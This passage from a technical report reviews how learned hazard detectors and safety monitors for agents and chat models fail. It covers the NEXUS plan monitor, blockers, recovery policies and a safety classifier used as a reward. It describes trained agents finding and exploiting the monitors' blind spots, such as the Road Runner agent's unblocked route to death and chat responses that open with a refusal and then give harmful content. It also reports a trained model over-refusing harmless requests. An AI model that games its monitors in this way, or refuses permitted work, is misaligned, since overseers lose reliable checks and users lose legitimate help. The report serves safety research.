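*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses fixed rules and a learned score to check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Nine rules cover problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and overspending. A separate check searches the plan's details for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious web addresses. The score comes from a logistic regression with Platt scaling, whose nine inputs include the number of steps and whether any step deletes something.

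The monitor blocks a plan with two or more critical violations. If there is only one, it blocks the plan when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. For lesser violations, it asks for confirmation or a revised plan. When no rule applies, it still asks for confirmation if the score is at least 0.70. The table gives results for 128 synthetic plans, of which 103 were unsafe.

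| Monitor | Unsafe plans caught | False alarms (25 safe plans) | Correct choice among the four actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 97 | 1 | 36.7% |
| Score only | 39 | 0 | 19.5% |
| Full monitor | 97 | 1 | 64.1% |

Adding the score caught no additional unsafe plans, but it changed 35 requests for confirmation into blocks, all correctly. The score was therefore useful for deciding how strongly to respond once a rule had found a problem.

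Hossain and colleagues report that the monitor allowed six unsafe plans, all with weak or absent rule signals. The monitor allows a plan only if the detector's score is below 0.70 and no rule above the lowest severity applies, so the detector and the rules both missed these plans.

The researchers also trained stronger classifiers with extra details about each plan. Three of them caught 94.2% of the unsafe plans, the same share as the rules. A small neural network caught all 103 unsafe plans, but only 80.5% of its alarms were correct. Unsafe plans made up the same share of the test, so the network must have flagged every plan.

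In two other tests, the input lacked the needed information. The first used 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks that often called for the same tools. The monitor saw the tools but not the user's request, and flagged about 70% of the harmful tasks and 68% of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold or retraining the monitor could not fix this, because the difference between harmful and harmless tasks was in the request.

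In the second test, the danger built up over several turns of a conversation. For example, an agent might read a sensitive file in one turn and send its contents to an outside address two turns later. The monitor checked each turn separately and missed the critical turn in all 95 unsafe conversations. When the researchers gave it a record of earlier turns, including which sensitive items the agent had seen and which permissions it had used, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate conversations. The researchers wrote these conversations to fit the same four kinds of danger that the record was designed to catch, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in real use. But the test does show that a missing input can be mistaken for a bad rule.

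The monitor did worse on 200 plans that the researchers wrote without matching the vocabulary of its rules. Its table of outcomes shows that it allowed 23 of the 165 plans that called for some intervention and interrupted 16 of the 35 safe ones. (The paper's summary gives a higher rate of unsafe plans allowed, 21% instead of 14%.)

### A measure that did not learn from the rule

One way to look for shared misses is to run a third measure whose errors have a different source. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, trained one on ordinary driving, with no crash labels and no labels from a rule. Their network learns how much space road users normally keep between them in a given context, such as a certain speed and direction of approach. A gap that is unusually small for its context gets a high risk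 score:

M = log₁₀[ln 0.5 ÷ ln P(S > s)]

P(S > s) is the probability that a normal gap S in the same context is larger than the observed gap s. If 99.9% of normal gaps are larger, the fraction is 0.693 ÷ 0.001, or about 693, and the score is 2.8. The 693 means that there is an even chance that none of 693 normal encounters has a gap this small.

The researchers compared the measure with four formulas on 2,591 real events from a US driving study (110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes). The area under the precision–recall curve summarises accuracy across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The table also gives the share of alarms that were correct when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the events, and the median warning time at each measure's most accurate threshold.

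| Measure | Area under the curve | Correct alarms at 90% caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure | 0.900 | 81.4% | 2.6 s |
| Emergency Index | 0.842 | 53.9% | 2.3 s |
| Anticipated Collision Time | 0.824 | 79.5% | 2.8 s |
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 0.818 | 67.4% | 2.8 s |
| Time Advantage | 0.700 | 64.0% | 1.7 s |

The formulas did best in rear-end events. There, the Emergency Index, which measures how strongly a driver would have to react, had a larger area under the curve (0.911) than a version of the learned measure that also used weather and recent motion (0.858). But with thresholds set to catch 90% of the events, that version had the highest share of correct alarms, 93.0% compared with 90.6% for time to collision. Its advantage was larger when the other road user was in an adjacent lane, where no threshold for time to collision caught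 90% of the events.

The choice of events may favour the learned measure, because several versions of it helped to select them. The recordings did not identify which road user the driver nearly hit, so the researchers decided by a vote among the methods and dropped events without a clear winner, which removed almost half of the original 4,875. The remaining events are those with the most agreement between methods, and the comparison provides little evidence about the others.

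The measure's results suggest that it could be useful in a review, but they are not evidence that a detector can outperform the rule that labelled its training data, because the measure never learned from a rule. Developers could run it on scenarios that the rule and the detector both marked safe, and replay those with the highest scores. It would also miss some hazards. If most drivers in its training data follow too closely, a dangerously short gap will look normal.

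### Finding label errors without deleting hard cases

Developers can also use the detector's scores to find wrong labels. The best-known method is confident learning, introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019). The developers split the data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model scores a case it was trained on. They then calculate the average score for each label. Suppose the cases that the rule marked hazardous have an average hazard score of 0.8. If a case that the rule marked safe scores 0.85, the method flags it as a probable miss by the rule, because it scores above the average for hazardous cases. The method flags probable false alarms in the same way, using the average for safe cases.

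For a detector trained on a rule, this method lists the cases where the detector most confidently disagrees with the rule, so it can't find errors that the detector has learned to copy. The method's theory assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the details of the case. A rule breaks that assumption because it gets the same kinds of cases wrong every time.

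*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) shows that examining disagreements can miss most bad labels. Reviewers checked the labels of 40,000 scanned pages and found that 11.8% were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, depending on the model, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label found at most 38% of them, because the model agreed with the bad label on the rest.

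A rule that is too strict or too lax is likely to make one-sided errors, which a newer method may handle better than confident learning. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that needs only the finished model and takes 14 seconds for 5,000 examples, whereas confident learning had to train four more models, which took about 23 minutes. In every run where some kinds of mislabelling were more common than others, the audit separated right labels from wrong ones better than confident learning did.

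Any method of this kind will also flag correct labels on difficult cases. In the study of scanned pages, between 47% and 62% of the pages on which model and label differed had correct labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in a standard set of small photographs did not match those that people recognised. A label can be correct even when many models disagree with it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined images for which all 66 classifiers in a test disagreed with the label. Many of the labels were wrong, but 204 images of single objects had correct ones.

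Deleting the flagged cases automatically is dangerous. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes a common version, which removes the examples in each class whose labels the model is least confident about. Suppose the rule marked 1,000 training scenarios hazardous, of which 980 are tailgating and 20 are cut-ins. The detector has seen few cut-ins and gives them low scores. If the developers delete the 2% of hazardous cases with the lowest scores, they may delete all 20 cut-ins, leaving none to retrain the detector on. If they clean the test set in the same way, the detector's measured accuracy will go up.

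Developers should therefore replay each flagged case, which takes little effort in a simulator. If the replay shows that the rule was wrong, they correct the label and look for other cases with the same error. If it confirms the hazard, they keep the case and generate more like it, because the low score shows that the detector has not yet learned to recognize that kind of danger.

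## Using the detector in reinforcement learning and how training exposes its errors

So far, the developers have chosen the scenarios for comparing the detector with the rule. Once reinforcement learning starts, the agent's actions determine which situations the detector evaluates, and the detector's outputs affect what the agent learns. How much harm an error does depends on how the developers connect the detector to the agent, and the table compares four ways to do this.

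| What an alarm does | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts a penalty from the reward | The agent learns of the danger only from the harm itself | A safe action looks worse than it is, so the agent may avoid it |
| Replaces the action | The dangerous action goes ahead | The agent can't take a safe action that it may need |
| Hands control to a recovery policy | The dangerous action goes ahead | The agent loses control for a while, and its task stalls |
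| Moves the action to a nearby safe one | The dangerous action goes ahead unchanged | The action changes for no reason, but often only slightly |

### Subtracting a penalty

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe the best-known version of the penalty. Their agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward for each action in each state. Training normally moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from that target:

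target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

F(s′) is the detector's score for the next state, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 10 and the detector gives a safe lane change a score of 0.3. The agent then loses 3 points for changing lanes, so it will stay in its lane unless the change earns more than that.

The detector in this study learned from lives the agent lost in Atari games during training, rather than from a rule beforehand. Whenever the agent lost a life, the researchers labelled the last few states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The number of states labelled dangerous is the fear radius, which works like a horizon. A small radius did not seem to help, because the score then rises only once the catastrophe is inevitable. The 2-second rule described earlier has the same weakness, since its first alarm comes too late for the car to stop.

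Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses when the detector is perfect. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With λ at 2 and ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. A strict rule can make this guarantee useless. If the rule marks half of all good driving as dangerous, ε is 0.5 and, with λ still at 2, the possible loss is 1, the whole range of the reward.

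According to a second theorem, the loss caused by an imperfect detector's classification errors shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training examples. The proof uses a standard bound on a classifier's error, which here requires the training examples to come from the same mix of states that the finished policy visits. The examples used to train a detector beforehand do not come from that mix. The bound also contains a factor of 3,200, so for a classifier with a VC dimension (a measure of how complicated a pattern it can fit) of 1,000, it gives no useful limit on the error until there are more than 3 million examples.

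In the experiments, intrinsic fear raised the agent's score in Seaquest and Asteroids, reduced catastrophes in Asteroids, and helped most in Freeway. Lipton and colleagues explain that a large negative reward for each catastrophe is not enough because once an agent avoids catastrophes, they disappear from its store of recent experience, and later training can undo what it learned. They keep the detector's examples of danger permanently.

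### Replacing the action

A blocker checks the proposed action a in state s before it takes effect:

action taken = a if B(s, a) ≤ threshold, otherwise a safe substitute

Saunders and colleagues also gave the agent a penalty whenever the blocker intervened. The substitute action differed across their three games. In Pong, it was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous so that the agent always had a move.

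They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks too much, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. This makes the false alarm rate low enough for the agent to learn and accepts whatever miss rate results. It works only if some threshold allows both learning and safety.

A blocker that checks one action at a time can't prevent harm that takes many steps to develop. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) address this in *Look Before You Leap* by using a learned model of the environment to predict several steps ahead. Several blockers score each predicted state, and if any state's average score exceeds the threshold, a planning program replaces the current action. The agent's penalty grows with the blockers' score, and grows faster above a set limit. In five simulated tasks, this approach led to fewer catastrophes than the method of Saunders and colleagues. The learned model adds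 another source of error, since even a blocker that judges every state correctly will miss a hazard if the model predicts the wrong future.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

In the grid-world study described earlier, a hand-written safe policy took over when the detector raised an alarm. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained the safe policy too. Their detector estimates the risk of a future violation, such as hitting a wall:

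risk now = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected risk one step later

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount below 1. If the risk of the proposed action is above a limit ε, the agent instead follows the recovery policy, whose only objective is to lower the risk.

The discount γ and the limit ε together determine how early the recovery policy can take over. A violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk of γᵏ. With γ at 0.8, ε at 0.1 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the recovery policy can take over no earlier than 10 steps, or 1 second, before a crash. A car that needs 2.5 seconds' warning would require a γ of at least 0.912.

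The researchers trained the detector and the recovery policy before the agent started its task. They deliberately collected examples of violations, for instance by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle. They tested this preparation on a task in which a robot had to pull out a block without toppling others. Skipping the preparation hurt performance badly, while freezing the detector and the recovery policy afterwards hurt it much less. The researchers used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 also gave good results.

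The agent also has to learn what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. The researchers therefore recorded each outcome with the action the agent had proposed, even when the recovery policy had acted instead. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task, probably because it kept proposing actions that the recovery policy overrode.

Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about 3 times as many on a physical surgical robot. The alternatives included penalties and other ways of building safety into the agent's objective. Most of them used the same pre-trained detector, which is good evidence that how the detector is connected to the agent matters as well as the detector itself.

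In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The detector had raised the alarm, but either the alarm came too late or the recovery policy was not good enough. Developers should count these cases separately from misses, because retraining the detector on more hazards may not fix them.

### Moving to a nearby safe action

A recovery policy ignores the agent's task while it is in control. For four-legged robots, Ju and colleagues instead change the proposed action as little as possible. Their detector gives a safety score for the next H steps, and their filter limits how fast that score may fall, much as a control barrier function does. To find the smallest sufficient change, the filter treats the score as a straight-line function of the action. If the proposed action u₀ breaks the limit, the new action is

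u = u₀ + (c − g·u₀) ÷ (|g|² + σ²/k) × g

Here g is how the score changes with the action, c is the level that g·u has to reach, σ measures how much an ensemble of five networks disagrees, and k is a constant, set to 1,000. In the car example, the action is the acceleration. Suppose the agent proposes to hold its speed (u₀ = 0), each extra 1 m/s² lowers the score by 0.1 (g = −0.1), and c is 0.3. If the networks agree, then

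u = 0 + 0.3 ÷ 0.01 × (−0.1) = −3 m/s²

The car brakes at 3 m/s², but at only 2.7 m/s² if the networks disagree and σ is 1. Braking less when uncertainty is greater seems backwards for a safety device, although the method partly compensates by combining the networks' scores cautiously.

The straight-line approximation gets worse as the correction gets larger. Ju and colleagues therefore add to the agent's training loss the squared distance between the action it proposes and the action the filter allows, so the agent learns to propose actions that need little correction.

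They tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The best was 25 steps, or half a second. The shortest missed slow failures, and the longest made the filter so cautious that the robot performed worse.

They also compared their detector with one built like SafeFall, the humanoid fall detector. On flat ground with random pushes, the new detector missed 8.0% of unsafe episodes, compared with 16.8% for the SafeFall-style one, but raised false alarms on 7.4% of safe episodes, compared with 1.6%. Its warnings came about 30 steps before a failure instead of 12. (The paper calls a miss a "false positive", and the overall accuracies it reports, about 62% for both, do not fit these error rates.) Robots trained by reinforcement learning with either detector as the filter coped about equally well with noisy actions, but those trained with the new detector coped better with pushes. The extra false alarms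 apparently did little harm, which makes sense if each one changes the action only slightly.

An earlier version of the filter predicted the next state with the simulator's standard physics. On rough ground with strong pushes, the predicted score sometimes fell to about 0.5 while the score for the actual next state stayed near 1, so the filter made unnecessary corrections. The researchers switched to a detector that takes the action as an input and needs no physics model.

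### A distance rule beside a learned look-ahead

None of these four studies used a hand-written hazard rule. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, kept one running throughout training. Their simulated car drove on a three-lane motorway with up to six other vehicles around it. It received 20 numbers, mostly the distances and relative speeds of those vehicles, and chose among 8 actions. An action passed the rule if

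gap − T × closing speed > minimum gap

where T is a minimum time to collision. If the action failed, the program substituted hard braking, braking or holding speed, depending on how close a collision was, and recorded a large penalty.

The second module checks further ahead by using a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, to predict the next several states. The program applies the same rule to each one. If any predicted state breaks the rule, the agent gets another large penalty, but the program doesn't change the agent's action. The network learned from records of an agent trained with the rule alone.

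Unlike a detector that copies the rule, this network predicts traffic, and the rule still defines danger. If the gap is steady but the network predicts that the car ahead will slow down, the closing speed rises in the predicted states and the rule fires. Looking ahead can correct the rule's short horizon, but not a missing object type or a badly chosen T.

The rule alone already made a large difference. In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier study of the same kind of task, agents trained without a safety check always ended up colliding, while those trained with one learned to drive well. To test what the look-ahead added, Baheri and colleagues trained agents for 3,500 episodes of up to 200 steps with both modules, with the rule alone and with neither. The agent with both earned more reward than the agent with the rule alone and had significantly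 fewer collisions in 3,000 test runs after training. The paper shows the collision results in a bar chart without exact figures. The test compared one trained agent of each kind, so part of the difference could be luck in training.

A follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network* (Baheri, 2020), predicts three possible futures and applies the penalty if any of them breaks the rule. This reduced collisions further in traffic of 6 to 24 vehicles. Penalising the worst of three futures should reduce misses but increase false alarms, though the study does not count either.

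### A blocker that failed after 16 million frames

Saunders and colleagues let training run long enough to show how an agent can find a detector's mistakes. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions, which were its only labels, and took over the blocking for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

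The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, but with the blocker they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders. The Pong blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by an agent that had earlier been rewarded for going there.

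Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers measured how often a trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophic action while the blocker was on.

| Agent's choice of actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
| Always its top choice | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

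Random choices caused only a small share of the attempts. Most occurred because the agent forgot the danger as it kept learning, an effect Lipton and colleagues had described. Switching off the detector once the agent seems safe would therefore be too early.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out what the labels cost. The time a person needs is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker has to learn from. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. A rule that takes a millisecond per observation could label those 12 million observations in 3.3 hours, which is a strong argument for the method in this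 report wherever a rule is possible.

Blocking can also distort the data. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay to the left of the first barrier, where nobody blocked it, so it rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some games with the agent in the middle or on the right.

Road Runner was harder because an agent could score more by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The first blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and the death rate stayed low for most of the training. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker did not detect the danger, presumably because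 few of its training examples looked like this, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without a blocker.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. They looked for wrong labels partly by checking frames where the blocker disagreed with the human label, so this is direct evidence that reviewing disagreements can help. But at 0.0001 per frame, the agent would still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

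### Why accuracy before training does not carry over

Training changes the mix of hazards and can raise the miss rate of an unchanged detector (see the section on calibration). In the driving example with 10,000 scenarios, the detector caught 560 of up to 891 hazards and missed up to 331. The rule caught 240 of those missed hazards. Suppose the agent learns from penalties to avoid nine tenths of the hazards that the detector catches and none of the others. That leaves 56 caught and 331 missed. The driving is safer because the total falls from 891 hazards to 387, but the detector's miss rate rises from 37% to 86%.

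The situation is worse when a missed hazard earns more reward than safe behaviour, because reinforcement learning tries many actions and repeats those that earn the most reward. If a detector misses 1% of hazards, its misses are independent, and the agent tries 300 different dangerous shortcuts, there is a 95% chance that the detector misses at least one. One is enough, because training will then make that shortcut common. The detector's miss rate on a test set with one example of each shortcut would still be about 1%.

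Choosing the best of several actions has the same effect on a smaller scale. In tests, the agent in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) generates 16 possible actions, discards those that its hazard detector classifies as unsafe and takes the most rewarding of the rest. If all 16 are dangerous and the detector has a 5% chance of missing each one, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes. According to the paper, filtering reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them, because the detector learns from limited data.

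An agent can also exploit the rule's errors if the detector has learned them. If the reward favours keeping other cars from cutting in, the agent may learn to drive 5 m behind the car ahead at the same speed. Because the gap is steady, neither the time-to-collision rule nor the detector will flag this as a hazard. Their disagreement rate will stay low or even fall as this behaviour becomes more common, and developers could mistake that for a sign that the detector is improving.

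### A safety judge as the reward for a language model

The most detailed recent test of these effects, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial safety classifier called Jev to train two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Jev gives the probability p that a response meaningfully helps someone cause harm. The researchers compared its classifications with human labels and with those of other models. The study had no hand-coded rule, so it covers the later steps of the method but not disagreements between a rule and the detector trained to copy it.

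Jev's confidence is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Before training, they set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 calibration examples were correct. Responses with p at or below 0.07 therefore pass, those at or above 0.93 count as harmful, and a second model can judge the rest. A harmful response that passes is a confident miss, which the second model never checks.

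On a standard test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Other classifiers often made the same mistakes. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30, compared with about 3 if the two models' errors were independent, and WildGuard missed 16. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the second model would have had to judge 63% of all responses instead of 19%.

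During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. In some runs the reward was the probability that the response was harmless, 1 − p. In others it was simply 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, estimated two quantities that are easy to confuse:

- the share of the remaining harmful responses that Jev confidently passed
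- the number of such responses as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts

With the probability reward, the share rose in most comparisons, but the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it dropped from 1.48% to 0.54%. Training removed the harm that Jev recognised faster than the harm it missed, as in the driving example. With the yes-or-no reward, the amount of missed harm rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

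A standard safety benchmark would not have revealed this, because training appeared to improve the results. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% with the yes-or-no reward, and to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two runs with the probability reward.

The form of the reward affects how much the model can learn from each prompt. A response with p at 0.45 and one with p at 0.05 both earn 1 under the yes-or-no reward, so training does not favor the second. If all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward and 70–75% with the probability reward. This is a reason to base a hazard detector's penalty on the score itself. The evidence is limited to one chat model, because the researchers did not try the yes-or-no reward on Qwen.

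The result also depended on which model measured it. When WildGuard supplied the reward, the amount of missed harm did not change when measured with Qwen3Guard. When measured with a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, it rose in both runs, and the rise in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant. Most of the extra responses began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content.

Two people then labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. They judged 13.3% of the responses that Qwen3Guard flagged and Jev confidently passed to be harmful, with a 95% interval of 5.0% to 23.3%. The reference models had overstated the level of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. The audit did not cover the runs with the yes-or-no reward, so no human labels confirm the rise there. The two people often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.21, where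 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they never both judged the same confident miss harmful. Many of these cases may be unclear even to careful reviewers.

The final human labels marked 10 of the confidently passed responses as harmful. The second judge model caught none of them, and two much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one.

The reward for harmlessness also made the chat models less useful. Adding a term for helpfulness largely fixed this for Llama. Attack success was 3.3% or less, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 53–59% of comparisons. But some models became too cautious. In its two runs with the plain probability reward, Qwen refused 48% and 77% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 18% before training.

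### Safeguards during training

The simplest safeguard is to leave the detector in place permanently. The Pong experiment supports this, and so does a medical study, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents with eight methods to manage diabetes in simulated patients. Policies that met the safety requirements in training often violated them with new patients. Filtering out unsafe actions after training raised the time that blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13–14% for strong methods. The filter relied on a learned model of how patients respond, so it could also fail with patients unlike those in its data.

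Running the rule alongside the detector gives a second check wherever the rule has the inputs it needs. In the example where the detector misses 331 hazards, the rule would catch 240 of them, and both would miss the other 91. Baheri and colleagues tested a rule alongside a learned predictor, but that predictor was not trained to reproduce the rule. If the agent trains outside the simulator, the rule may lack the privileged state it needs. Developers could then pause training at intervals, run the current agent in the simulator and compare the rule with the detector.

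New disagreements are worth logging with the date and the agent's version, because a sudden increase may mean that the agent has found a weakness. Developers can then review them with the procedure from the previous section. Saunders and colleagues reviewed disagreements only after the blocker had failed, and they used human labels instead of a rule. Lee and colleagues compared classifiers throughout training, and their experience with WildGuard suggests using two reference judges with different weaknesses.

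Developers also need to audit cases that the rule and the detector both label safe, because shared errors don't show up as disagreements. The human audit of Jev included such cases and found about 0.1% of them harmful. In a run of 76,800 responses, that could mean more than 70 unflagged harmful responses. The audit covered only the last 50 steps of training, so it can't show whether the rate was rising. In a simulator, developers can continuously count crashes that happen without an alarm from either the rule or the detector, which takes less work than an audit. If that count rises while the disagreement rate stays flat, the agent is probably exploiting a shared error.

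The detector will need updates as the agent changes, and each update can erase some of what it learned earlier. As a robot gets better at walking, falls become rare, and a detector that trains only on recent data may stop recognising them. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe examples in a separate store and draw 80% of each training batch from it. They did not test the system without this store, so its effect is unknown. Baheri and colleagues proposed retraining their predictor every 100 episodes or so, and Saunders and colleagues proposed further periods of human labelling, but neither team tested its proposal.

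After an update, the developers must recheck the threshold because the new scores may mean something different. Conformal bounds need fresh calibration cases for the same reason. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored all 4,324 of their offline examples for 14 cents. The new version made 29 confident misses instead of 30 and still met the accuracy requirement at the old threshold of 0.93. They kept that threshold because one or two calibration examples would have lowered a newly chosen one to 0.86. They also repeated the reinforcement learning test with the new version, since offline checks can't show how an agent will respond to it.

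Sandoval and Topcu tested a way to decide when an update is necessary. Their error estimators predict whether a classifier's verdict is wrong and, without new labels, also detect when the incoming cases have changed. In a simulated deployment, the system detected all ten kinds of attack that were absent from the estimators' training data. It repaired most of the resulting problems by updating only the estimators and retrained the classifier when that failed. The attacks did not adapt to the classifier the way an agent in training does, so the method still needs to be tested during reinforcement learning.
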